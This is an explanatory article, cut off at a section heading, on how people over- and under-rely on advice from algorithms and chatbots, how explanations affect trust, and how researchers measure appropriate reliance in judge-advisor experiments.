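# Overreliance and effective use of algorithmic advice, and how explanations affect trust

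## Decision aids, reliance, trust and explanation

A decision aid is a system that advises a person who makes the final decision. Examples include a program that marks suspicious shadows on scans for a radiologist, software that scores loan applicants for a bank clerk, and a chatbot that someone asks whether to refinance a mortgage. Because the person makes the decision, the aid's value depends on both how often its advice is right and what the person does with that advice.

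Overreliance means relying on advice one should not follow, and underreliance means rejecting or discounting advice one should follow. Effective use is reliance that leads to better decisions than the person would make alone, and ideally better than the aid would make alone. Researchers first studied these problems in cockpits, on ships' bridges and in factories, and later in work with statistical models and large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A common proposal is to explain the aid's advice so that people know when to follow it. Whether this works depends on several distinctions that everyday speech blurs.

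### The judge-advisor setting

Most experiments on advice use a design that psychologists first used to study advice between people. One participant, the "judge", has to make a decision, an "advisor" offers an opinion, and the judge is free to use or ignore it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, describe how researchers adapted this design by making the advisor an AI system, and how such studies surged around 2020.

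In a typical trial, participants make a judgment, see advice and then judge again. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of an individual, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language, and had to pick out the features the system had highlighted to show they had read it. Finally, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again. In a numerical version, participants might estimate the distance between two cities, see another estimate and revise their own.

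Asking people for an answer before they see the advice helps researchers judge whether the advice influenced them. If a clerk and a program both favour refusing a loan, the program may have had no influence, since the clerk might have refused anyway. A change between the first and the final answer is better evidence, and researchers have based several measures of reliance on such changes. The procedure is somewhat artificial, because outside the laboratory advice often arrives together with the problem, and the person never forms a separate view. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used a step-by-step procedure, while only four had people decide with the advice already in front of them (some did both).

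### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude of willingness to depend on an aid because one expects it to do well, while reliance is the act of letting its advice determine or influence one's decision. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They place it in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. For example, a nurse who has seen a dosing program give sound answers believes it works well, so she trusts it, intends to follow its advice tonight and then follows it.

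A widely used definition from organisational research treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) still defines trust in those terms. Lee and See instead call trust an attitude, because workload, self-confidence and the operator's grasp of the situation also shape what people intend and do, and a definition that included behaviour would attribute the effects of those factors to trust. Both definitions distinguish trusting an aid from acting on its advice.

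People can trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, and cases where switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may also have to rely on a system they have little trust in, for example if their employer allows no other procedure. Ibrahim and colleagues add motives for relying on a system that have little to do with trust, such as saving time and reducing workload.

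*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which students relied on an AI assistant without much trust in it, even though nobody compelled them to. The 123 students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. Each then discussed five of the questions with a language-model assistant and answered those five again. After every conversation, the screen showed the correct answer. For 37 of the students, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations.

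These students noticed that the assistant was often wrong. They rated how often it had been wrong at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, and their likelihood of following it in a real situation at only 2.5. Yet in the fifth conversation 61% of them switched to its answer, when the researchers' estimate of chance switching averaged about 40%. The fifth question was one the student had felt least sure about, which probably explains much of the result. In the fourth conversation, on questions that students had answered with high confidence, only 35% of those the assistant disagreed with switched to its answer. People with no firm view may take advice from a source they think poor. The students rated the assistant after the fifth conversation, so they may have trusted it somewhat more when deciding than the ratings suggest.

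*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022; XAI is short for "explainable artificial intelligence") argues that questionnaires are suited to measuring trust, because it is a state of mind, and that observed behaviour is suited to measuring reliance. A later survey, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), found that the two kinds of measure diverged in multiple studies. An experiment in which people report more trust after an explanation therefore does not show that they followed more advice, let alone that they followed the right advice.

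### Misuse, disuse and trust that fits

The usual terms for failures of reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who distinguished four ways people deal with automation. *Use* means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the machine or to make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse. *Abuse* means that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine does not do. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse.

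Lee and See collected cases of operators relying on automation too much or too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. When the automatic navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

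Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace many of them to designers who overlooked how rare the danger is. Suppose that one case in a thousand has a fault, and that an alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds by mistake in 1% of cases without a fault. In a thousand cases, it sounds about once for a real fault and about ten times by mistake. An operator who starts to ignore it is responding to experience, since most of its alarms are false despite its low error rates.

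Autopilots and controllers act on their own until somebody intervenes, whereas a decision aid only advises. The terms "misuse" and "disuse" apply to both, and Ibrahim and colleagues equate them with overreliance and underreliance, respectively.

Lee and See added the standard that trust should match what the system can do, which they call calibration. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it is distrust, which may lead to disuse. On this view, increasing trust is an improvement only when people trusted the system too little before. A trusting disposition is also not the same as carelessness. Lee and See cite an experiment with automation of constant reliability in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%.

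Trust needs more than calibration on average, and Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor if someone trusts an aid that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the aid or a particular moment. If an aid is right in 95% of common cases and 60% of rare ones, a user who expects 90% accuracy everywhere may be about right overall but trusts the aid too much in the rare cases.

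Even users with well-calibrated trust, who know that an aid errs in one case out of ten, cannot tell from its past performance whether it is wrong in the case in front of them. The main reason to hope that explanations will help is that they might let users make this judgment.

### Interpretability and the kinds of explanation

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system arrives at its output. An explanation is information that a person receives about how the system works or why it gave a particular piece of advice. A system can be opaque and still come with a fluent explanation, or be transparent and come with none.

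*Effects of Algorithmic Decision-Making and Interpretability on Human Behavior* (Anand, Bizer and colleagues, 2018), a short research plan by computer scientists, economists and legal scholars, groups the technical methods by where the explanation comes from. Some models are simple enough for people to read the explanation directly, for example as a path through a decision tree (a branching series of questions), a single rule, or the weight of one feature in a linear model. A bank with such a model could show its clerk the rule itself, such as "refuse anyone with two missed payments and no guarantor".

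A large neural network contains no such line to read, so engineers produce an explanation afterwards, or "post hoc". They treat the model as a black box and either learn from its outputs or alter the inputs and observe what changes. The bank's engineers might find that raising an applicant's income by a tenth doesn't change the refusal, but deleting one missed payment turns it into an approval. From this they infer that the missed payment mattered. The inference may be sound, but reading the printed rule requires no such inference because the rule is the model.

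Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, for example that an applicant was refused because of missed payments. A global explanation covers the whole system, such as that payment history counts for more than income across all applicants. A clerk can't infer the reason for a particular decision from a global explanation alone, because a factor that counts for little in general can decide a particular case.

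Lee and See also distinguish information on process, which describes how the automation operates, from information on performance, which describes what it achieves. "The program compares the applicant with earlier borrowers" describes process. "The program was right in 87 of its last 100 cases" describes accuracy without explaining how the program works. A method can perform badly even if it sounds sensible, or well even if nobody can follow it. Researchers therefore study accuracy information separately. One example is *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026), a judge-advisor study of advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two.

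Language models have made explanations in prose common. Instead of a rule or a list of weights, the user reads an argument, for example that a smaller loan would be safer because the applicant has changed jobs twice and rents are rising in the area. Such an argument may not describe how the model reached its answer, even if it appears to. Jones and colleagues assigned their assistant an answer to defend before each conversation began, and it produced arguments for both true and false answers. The reasons it gave users did not include the instruction that had fixed the answer.

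### Disclosure, and a physician with a scan

Disclosure means telling someone that an aid is in use, without saying how it works. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), students preparing a course schedule read that their academic adviser had an AI system available to help select and order the courses. The notice did not explain why the system might recommend one course over another.

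Disclosure and explanation can also go to different people. Anand and colleagues planned a bargaining experiment in which one side could consult an aid before making an offer. The people receiving the offers would learn that the other side had an aid. In a separate condition, the people making the offers would see explanations of the aid's estimates. If an experimenter introduced both at once, nobody could tell whether a change in behaviour came from the aid's presence or from the explanations.

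An example in the same plan shows why the effect of an explanation is hard to predict. A physician diagnoses a patient from an MRI scan with advice from a system, which she trusts because her experience with it has been good and it is commonly known to be superior. Her diagnoses become more accurate with its help. If the system also explains its advice, she may trust it more. But the explanation may also reveal that the system uses features of the image that are unfamiliar to her, and she may then grow suspicious and rely on her own, less accurate assessment.

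Anand and colleagues based this hypothesis on earlier studies of how people respond to information and openness, and had not tested it on physicians. The physician's suspicion would also be reasonable. An unfamiliar feature may be a real sign of disease that physicians have not learned to look for, or an accident of the images the system learned from. If it is a real sign, her distrust deprives the patient of a correct diagnosis, but if it is an accident, her distrust may protect the patient from a wrong one. A questionnaire would record the same fall in trust in both cases, but the explanation helps only if it lets her tell a real sign from an accident.

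## Telling overreliance from effective use

Researchers who know the right answers can sort each piece of advice by whether it was right and whether the person followed it.

| | The person follows the advice | The person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct reliance | Underreliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024) use similar definitions in *A Survey of AI Reliance*, but they found so many competing definitions and measures that they call the state of the research "rather chaotic and unstructured". Part of the disagreement is over what "follow" means. The table puts a clerk who already agreed with the program in the same cell as one who changed her mind. It also sorts advice by whether it turned out to be right, which the person could not know when deciding.

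### A hundred loan applications

Suppose a clerk predicts whether each of 100 applicants will repay a loan. She writes down her own answer, sees a program's answer and then gives a final one. When the program agrees with her, she keeps her answer.

| Cases | Her first answer | The program's answer | What she does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | right | right | keeps it | 60 |
| 10 | right | wrong | keeps her own in 4, switches in 6 | 4 |
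| 20 | wrong | right | switches in 15, keeps her own in 5 | 15 |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | keeps it | 0 |

The clerk alone scores 70 and the program alone scores 80. With the program's advice she scores 79, which is nine points better than she would do alone and one point worse than if she had copied the program every time. Someone who picked the right answer whenever either of them had it would score 90, because neither has the right answer in the other ten cases.

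### Agreement, switching and the weight of advice

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the advice. The clerk's rate is 91%, because her final answer matches the program's in 60 + 6 + 15 + 10 cases. But her first answer already matched it in 70 cases, so most of the agreement did not come from the program's influence.

The same problem arises if researchers measure overreliance as agreement with wrong advice. The program is wrong in 20 cases and the clerk's final answer matches it in 16, a rate of 80%. But in ten of those 16 cases, she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice. Raees and Papangelis call this measure the traditional view, and found it in ten of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

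The switch fraction is the share of cases in which a person drops their first answer for the advice, out of those where the two differed. The clerk switches in 21 of 30 such cases, or 70%. Some researchers divide by all cases, which would give 21%, so readers need to check the denominator before comparing studies.

The switch fraction doesn't show whether the program's influence helped. With the same switch fraction of 70%, the clerk would have scored 89 if her 21 switches had included all 20 cases in which only the program was right, but 71 if they had included all ten cases in which only she was right.

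For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a person first estimates a distance at 300 km, reads advice of 400 km and settles on 340 km, the weight of advice is 40/100, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. The measure suits any answer on a scale, such as a price or a negotiation offer, and unlike a switch fraction, it captures partial influence.

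The formula is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it gives extreme values when the two are nearly equal. Someone who starts at 300 km, is advised 302 km and ends at 310 km has a weight of 5. Averages can also mislead, since a mean of 0.5 may come from a group in which everyone moved halfway to the advice or from one in which half adopted it and half ignored it.

More importantly, the true distance appears nowhere in the formula, so a high weight is neither good nor bad in itself. Statistics does supply a standard for some cases. If neither estimate is biased and their errors are independent, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

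best weight on the advice = (variance of the person's errors) / (variance of the person's errors + variance of the aid's errors)

If the person and the aid are equally accurate, the best weight on the aid's advice is 0.5. If the person's typical error is twice the aid's, the best weight is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. A person who moves halfway toward the advice is therefore using it well in the first case and far too little in the second.

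### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

To separate influence from coincidence, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures for tasks with distinct answers:

relative AI reliance = (cases where the person was wrong, the advice was right and the person switched to it) / (all cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right)

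relative self-reliance = (cases where the person was right, the advice was wrong and the person kept their answer) / (all cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong)

The clerk's relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 40%. Both measures leave out the 70 cases in which she and the program agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues argue that nobody can observe reliance when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same. They also don't count it as reliance when the final answer differs from both the first answer and the advice.

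Both measures use only cases where a person's first answer differs from the advice, which leaves few observations. Advice that confirms a mistake may also make a person more confident in it, and neither measure would capture this. Researchers can't compute either measure unless they asked for a first answer.

Neither relative AI reliance nor relative self-reliance means much alone, because someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports an experiment that compared kinds of explanation. Relative AI reliance was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher when explanations included examples than when they only highlighted features of the case. That result alone would have been a reason to recommend examples, but relative self-reliance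 was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how many cases of each kind there are. In the loan example, the final score is

60 + 20 × relative AI reliance + 10 × relative self-reliance

so a percentage point of relative AI reliance is worth twice as much as a point of relative self-reliance. To beat the program, the clerk has to save more cases by keeping her own right answers than she loses by keeping her own wrong ones. She saves four and loses five.

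Schemmer and colleagues tested the pair on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer, saw a program's answer and could then revise their own. For half of the participants, the program also highlighted the words that had influenced it. The program was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on eight of the 16.

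With the highlighting, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, which was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, which was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that participants were not just following more advice of every kind. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot rule out a modest fall in self-reliance, because each participant's figure was based on at most eight reviews. They also call the low relative AI reliance severe underreliance. But the advice was right only half the time, and participants' own first answers were right about 55% of the time, so people who couldn't tell good advice from bad had no reason to follow it.

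A single score for appropriate reliance can hide whether people distinguish right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against taking the higher score as evidence that people had become better at telling the two apart. When most advice is right, people can raise their score by following advice more often, regardless of whether it is right.

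### When following wrong advice is the best policy

Suppose that the clerk has no idea which of the 30 disagreements she should win. She knows only that the program is right in two thirds of them. If she follows it in a random share *q* of the 30 cases, her expected score is

60 + 20*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 70 + 10*q*

which is highest when *q* is 1. She should always follow the program and score 80, although this means following it in all ten cases where she was right and it was wrong. By outcome she overrelies as much as anyone could, but no other policy open to her does better.

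She followed the program in 70% of the disagreements. By the formula, someone who followed it in a random 70% would expect to score 77. Her 79 means that she has some ability to tell the cases apart, but not enough to justify overruling the program nine times.

Schemmer and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing random errors, which have no detectable pattern, from systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise. If all errors are random, people should always rely on either themselves or the machine, whichever is more accurate on average. Judging case by case helps only if some errors are systematic. They cite a more extreme example from earlier work on automation, in which the machine is right 99% of the time and the person 50%, so always relying on the machine is appropriate.

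One objection to outcome-based definitions is that they blame people for bad luck. A physician who follows an adviser that is right in 95 cases out of 100, with no sign that this case is an exception, has made a good decision even if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice proved correct, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on how well the person and the aid could each be expected to perform.

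The defence of outcome-based measures is mostly practical. Researchers can compute them without knowing how people reasoned. If they randomly assign people to two versions of an aid and give both groups the same cases, bad luck should affect the groups about equally, so a difference between them is still informative. Schemmer and colleagues also don't expect anyone to reach 100% on both of their measures, because nobody can detect random errors.

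This reply works for comparing two designs, but not for judging a person or deciding how much overreliance is too much, because an overreliance rate of 30% could reflect carelessness in one task and be the best anyone could do in another. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person with the aid outperforms both the person alone and the aid alone. Even the best policy would fail that test in a task with purely random errors, though they say they are concerned with tasks where many errors are systematic.

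### Following too often and following in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in how researchers usually interpret results. When people with an aid do worse than the aid alone, researchers infer that they should have followed it more. But researchers often find that most of the mistakes came from following wrong advice, which suggests that people should have followed it less. The clerk, for example, scores a point less than the program, but six of her eleven avoidable mistakes came from taking its wrong advice.

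Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often a person follows advice from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that the person adopts the advice when it differs from their own answer. For the clerk this is 21/30, or 70%. They then compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same two answers and the same information about each case.

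To apply this to the clerk, we need to know what information she has. Suppose she feels sure in 12 of the 30 disagreements and is right in eight of those. In the other 18, she is right only twice. The best rule is to keep her answer when she feels sure and follow the program otherwise, which scores 60 + 8 + 16, or 84. This rule follows the program in 18 of the 30 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 60%.

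| | What it represents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | always using the better of the two sources | 80 |
| Rational benchmark | the best rule, given the information in each case | 84 |
| Benchmark at the clerk's own reliance level | the best choice of cases if she must follow in 21 of the 30 | 83 |
| Actual performance | what the clerk did | 79 |

The third row shows a rational decision-maker who had to follow the program 21 times. She would follow it in all 18 unsure cases and three of the sure ones, and her expected score would be 83, one point lower than the 84 she could expect without that constraint. That point is the clerk's *reliance loss*, which comes from following too often. The clerk's own expected score is 79, and the four points between 83 and 79 are her *discrimination loss*, which comes from following in the wrong cases. To compare results from different experiments,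 Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gain that was available over the baseline. That gain is 84 − 80 = 4, so the clerk's reliance loss is 0.25 and her discrimination loss is 1.

The clerk's policy is overreliant, since she follows the program in 70% of disagreements when her information justifies only 60%. But telling her to trust it less would help little, because nearly all of her loss comes from choosing the wrong cases to follow it in. If she can't learn to choose better, she would even gain a point by following it every time.

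The framework also accounts for bad luck. Someone who follows the best rule still accepts wrong advice twice and rejects right advice four times. Judged by outcome, these six cases would be errors, but the benchmark already includes them, so they do not count against anyone.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments this way. The first, by Lai and Tan, also used fake hotel reviews. The program was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the participants' own answers. Participants with the program's advice did worse than the program alone, but Guo and colleagues conclude that the task was poorly suited to testing whether people and programs can complement each other.

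In the second, by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered questions from the American law school admission test with an aid about as accurate as they were. They did better with the aid than either they or the aid did alone, but explanations brought no further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the aid too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Accepting advice in the wrong cases caused a much larger loss. If that is right, lowering everyone's trust in the aid would have addressed the smaller problem.

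In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the aid's advice along with the question, and others made their own prediction before seeing the advice. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who had answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought their rate of reliance closer to the ideal without helping them judge when to follow the advice.

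A weak point of the framework is the rational benchmark, because researchers rarely know how much a person could have inferred from each case. When every case is different, as with written reviews, Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the benchmark by treating each outcome as if it had been knowable. For the clerk, this would raise the benchmark from 84 to 90 and her discrimination loss from four points to ten. The extra six points are due to bad luck, which the framework was supposed to exclude. Guo and colleagues used the upper bound for their main results and report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases to get a lower bound. A discrimination loss calculated from the upper bound may still be too large.

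The framework also assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the aid's, so it does not cover numerical estimates that fall between the two. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that reducing one of the two losses will probably affect the other.

### How often people and aids complement each other

Complementarity is a demanding standard because it requires a person with an aid to do better than either would alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that in many studies, people did better with an aid simply because the aid was more accurate than they were. They could have improved by always following it, so it is unclear why a person should be involved unless there are ethical or legal reasons.

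In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) ran the best-known test of how often people meet the standard. They registered their plan in advance, searched three databases for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, and combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. They compared people working with AI to people alone and to AI alone.

On average, the combinations did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples, was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This modest loss is relative to the better party in each experiment, so the combinations may still have done much better than people working alone. The loan clerk does nine points better with the program, but the clerk's result would still count as a small loss in this comparison.

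Within that average, Vaccaro and colleagues found gains from combining people with AI when the people were better alone, and losses when the AI was better. The example helps to explain the difference. A person who is stronger than the AI can keep most of their own answers and take advice only where it looks convincing. If the AI is stronger, overruling it is more likely than not to make the answer worse, unless the person is good at choosing when to do so. This explanation fits the results, but a comparison across experiments can't establish it, since tasks in which people are stronger may differ in other ways too.

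Later work has not overturned the average. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear. The agents search for papers, screen them and extract the results under a protocol that the researchers registered in advance. The estimated effect of combining humans and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, is −0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so it is weak evidence that combinations have become worse. The agents worked with minimal human involvement, and any mistakes they made in reading the papers would affect the estimate.

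*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies in a recent meta-analysis to check whether participants had enough opportunity to learn. The meta-analysis had found that combining humans and AI brought no average gain over the better of the two alone. Most of the studies lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their decisions had been correct. Studies that gave such feedback showed somewhat better results. Explanations were associated with gains over the better of the two alone when participants also received feedback, and with losses when they did not.

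This complaint about the evidence is reasonable, because people cannot learn which of an aid's errors are systematic if they never find out when it was wrong. But the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in many other ways, and the reanalysis describes its finding as tentative and recommends experiments that vary feedback directly.

### Laboratory tasks and real decisions

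Nearly all of these measures come from experiments that differ from ordinary work. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, seven simulated the AI system, and about 45% gave participants tasks unrelated to anything they knew about. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed the tasks in recent studies and argue that researchers have largely neglected to reproduce realistic decisions. They also found that getting people to engage with advice is very important but has drawbacks.

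Someone who knows nothing about a task has little basis for telling good advice from bad, so an experiment with novices may show a large discrimination loss that experts would not have. Low stakes may have a similar effect. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants an extra 12 cents for each correct answer, which gave them little reason to study a hotel review closely. A loan officer whose name is on the file has more reason to check, but she may also have 40 other files to review, so we can't assume that real decisions are always more careful.

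The mix of correct and incorrect advice also matters. Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews on which the program was right half the time, which gave them enough errors to measure self-reliance. But a program that is 86% accurate would normally be wrong on about two reviews in 16, and people who see errors that rarely may stop looking for them. Most of the experiments also study one-off interactions, according to Raees and Papangelis, so they provide little evidence about how reliance changes after months of use.

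Outside the laboratory, the information these measures need is often missing. A bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether they would have repaid, so it cannot tell whether a recommendation to refuse was right. Clerks who see the program's answer along with the file don't first give an answer of their own, so nobody can calculate a switch fraction, a weight of advice or either of Schemmer and colleagues' measures. The bank could ask clerks to record their own answer first, but the reanalysis of Fogliato and colleagues' experiment suggests this would change how clerks rely on the program.

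### Advice that is partly right

The measures for yes-or-no answers all assume that advice is either right or wrong. Suppose a person asks a chatbot whether to refinance a mortgage. The reply describes interest rates correctly but overlooks a fee for early repayment, and it recommends refinancing. The person accepts the part about rates, looks up the fee on their own and decides to wait a year. It is hard to say whether they followed the advice, because they accepted one part of it and rejected another.

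Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the usual measures don't work for language models. A person may rely on one claim in a reply and reject the next, or accept an argument and still choose the other option. A model may also argue for both options without recommending either, which leaves the person nothing to agree with. Over many turns, a chatbot may also influence how people frame the problem before they have formed their own answer. The judge-advisor design requires a clear separation between the person's view and the advice, which a conversation lacks.

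For long texts, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the output people adopt, for example by counting words or suggestions. This would work for a report or a piece of code, but it doesn't measure how much harm the adopted text could do, since one wrong number can be disastrous even if the other 500 words are harmless. They also recommend recording whether people open the sources a model cites and what follow-up questions they ask, which gives some idea of whether they checked the advice.

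Some questions, such as whether to leave a job or end a relationship, have no agreed answer against which to check advice. For these questions, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its results, such as whether people achieved their goals and whether their well-being suffered. Overreliance would then mean relying on the model and not getting the desired outcome, and underreliance would mean missing a desired outcome that relying on the model would have brought.

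This proposal lets researchers study questions that the older measures can't handle, but it brings back the problem of bad luck and makes it worse. A person may take good career advice and lose the new job in a recession six months later. Underreliance is even harder to identify, because researchers would have to know what would have happened if the person had taken the advice. They could estimate this on average by giving a random group of people access to a model and comparing how they fare with people who don't have it, but they couldn't tell which individuals had relied on it too much.

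## Why people follow wrong advice and reject right advice

A bank clerk who accepts a program's wrong recommendation may never have opened the applicant's file, or she may have read it, reached the right answer and abandoned that answer because the program disagreed. Someone who sees only her final answer would count both as overreliance, but making her read the file would help only in the first case. Several processes lead people to follow wrong advice or reject right advice even when the program doesn't explain its advice, and an explanation can strengthen or weaken each of them.

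### Automation bias

Automation bias is the habit of using an automated aid's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, when a person follows the aid's recommendation even though other available information contradicts it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made errors both when an automated aid missed events and when it gave wrong advice. In a simulated flight task, the students had to watch gauges and respond to certain readings while also doing other things. The gauges were always accurate. Some students also had an aid, reliable but not perfect, that announced when a reading called for a response. When the aid missed an event, these students responded about 59% of the time, while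 students without an aid responded to the same events about 97% of the time. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it in about 65% of cases.

The omission result is more striking because people did worse on those events with the aid than without it. The students had presumably learned that the gauges rarely showed anything the aid had not announced, and so looked at them less. A radiologist whose program marks suspicious shadows might likewise search the unmarked parts of a scan less closely. Most judge-advisor experiments would not detect this effect because they give advice on every case.

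In a 2000 follow-up, the same researchers held students accountable for their accuracy, and automation bias became less frequent. So the students could have checked the gauges more often than they did, which suggests that the bias was partly due to a lack of effort.

### The cost of checking

Checking advice takes time and attention, and the benefit may not justify the effort. If a right answer earns 20 cents and an aid is right nine times in ten, a check that catches every error earns an extra 20 cents in one case out of ten, or 2 cents per case on average. If the check takes a minute, someone who would not work a minute for 2 cents does better to copy the advice. If the aid is right only half the time, the same check is worth 10 cents. Copying advice to save effort is a mistake only if people overestimate the aid's reliability or care less about errors than they should.

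Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what people do when they can use a chatbot instead of reasoning for themselves. They used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once and the right one takes some work. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

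Of the 359 participants in the first study, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer to each problem. It gave a short rationale with every answer, so the experiment does not show how people treat advice given without reasons.

Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed the chatbot's right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Participants who worked alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one.

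The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach without help. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, although it includes problems on which participants never opened the chat. If the chatbot made no difference to those problems, the drop on the ones where participants did open it would be about 27 percentage points. Across all problems, participants with the chatbot solved about 51%, somewhat more than people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time.

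Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately handing over a single step, as when someone uses a calculator. But they recorded whether people followed the advice, and people can follow a wrong answer after thinking about it. A participant who worked through the bat-and-ball problem, reached the wrong answer of 10 cents and found that the chatbot agreed would also count as having surrendered.

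In the second study, with 485 participants, those given 30 seconds per problem opened the chat on 49.9% of problems, compared with 53.9% for those without a limit. The two groups followed its wrong answers about equally often (72.3% and 74.6%). These results count somewhat against the prediction that people who use a chatbot to save effort might use it more under a deadline. However, typing a question and reading the reply takes time, so the limit also made the chatbot harder to use.

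The third study, with 450 participants, supports the effort account more strongly. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every problem whether they had solved it. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, while participants without payment or feedback rejected 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2%, compared with 87.6%). So they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just less trusting of the chatbot.

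Payment and feedback also helped people solve problems without advice. Every participant worked on one problem without the chatbot, and the share who solved it rose from 42.4% to 64.2% with payment and feedback. On problems where the chatbot was wrong, the share rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. People reasoned more carefully, but they still did worse with wrong advice than with no advice, by about 19 points with payment and feedback and 12 points without them. The researchers introduced payment and feedback together, so how much each contributed is unknown.

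### Fluent answers and "I don't know"

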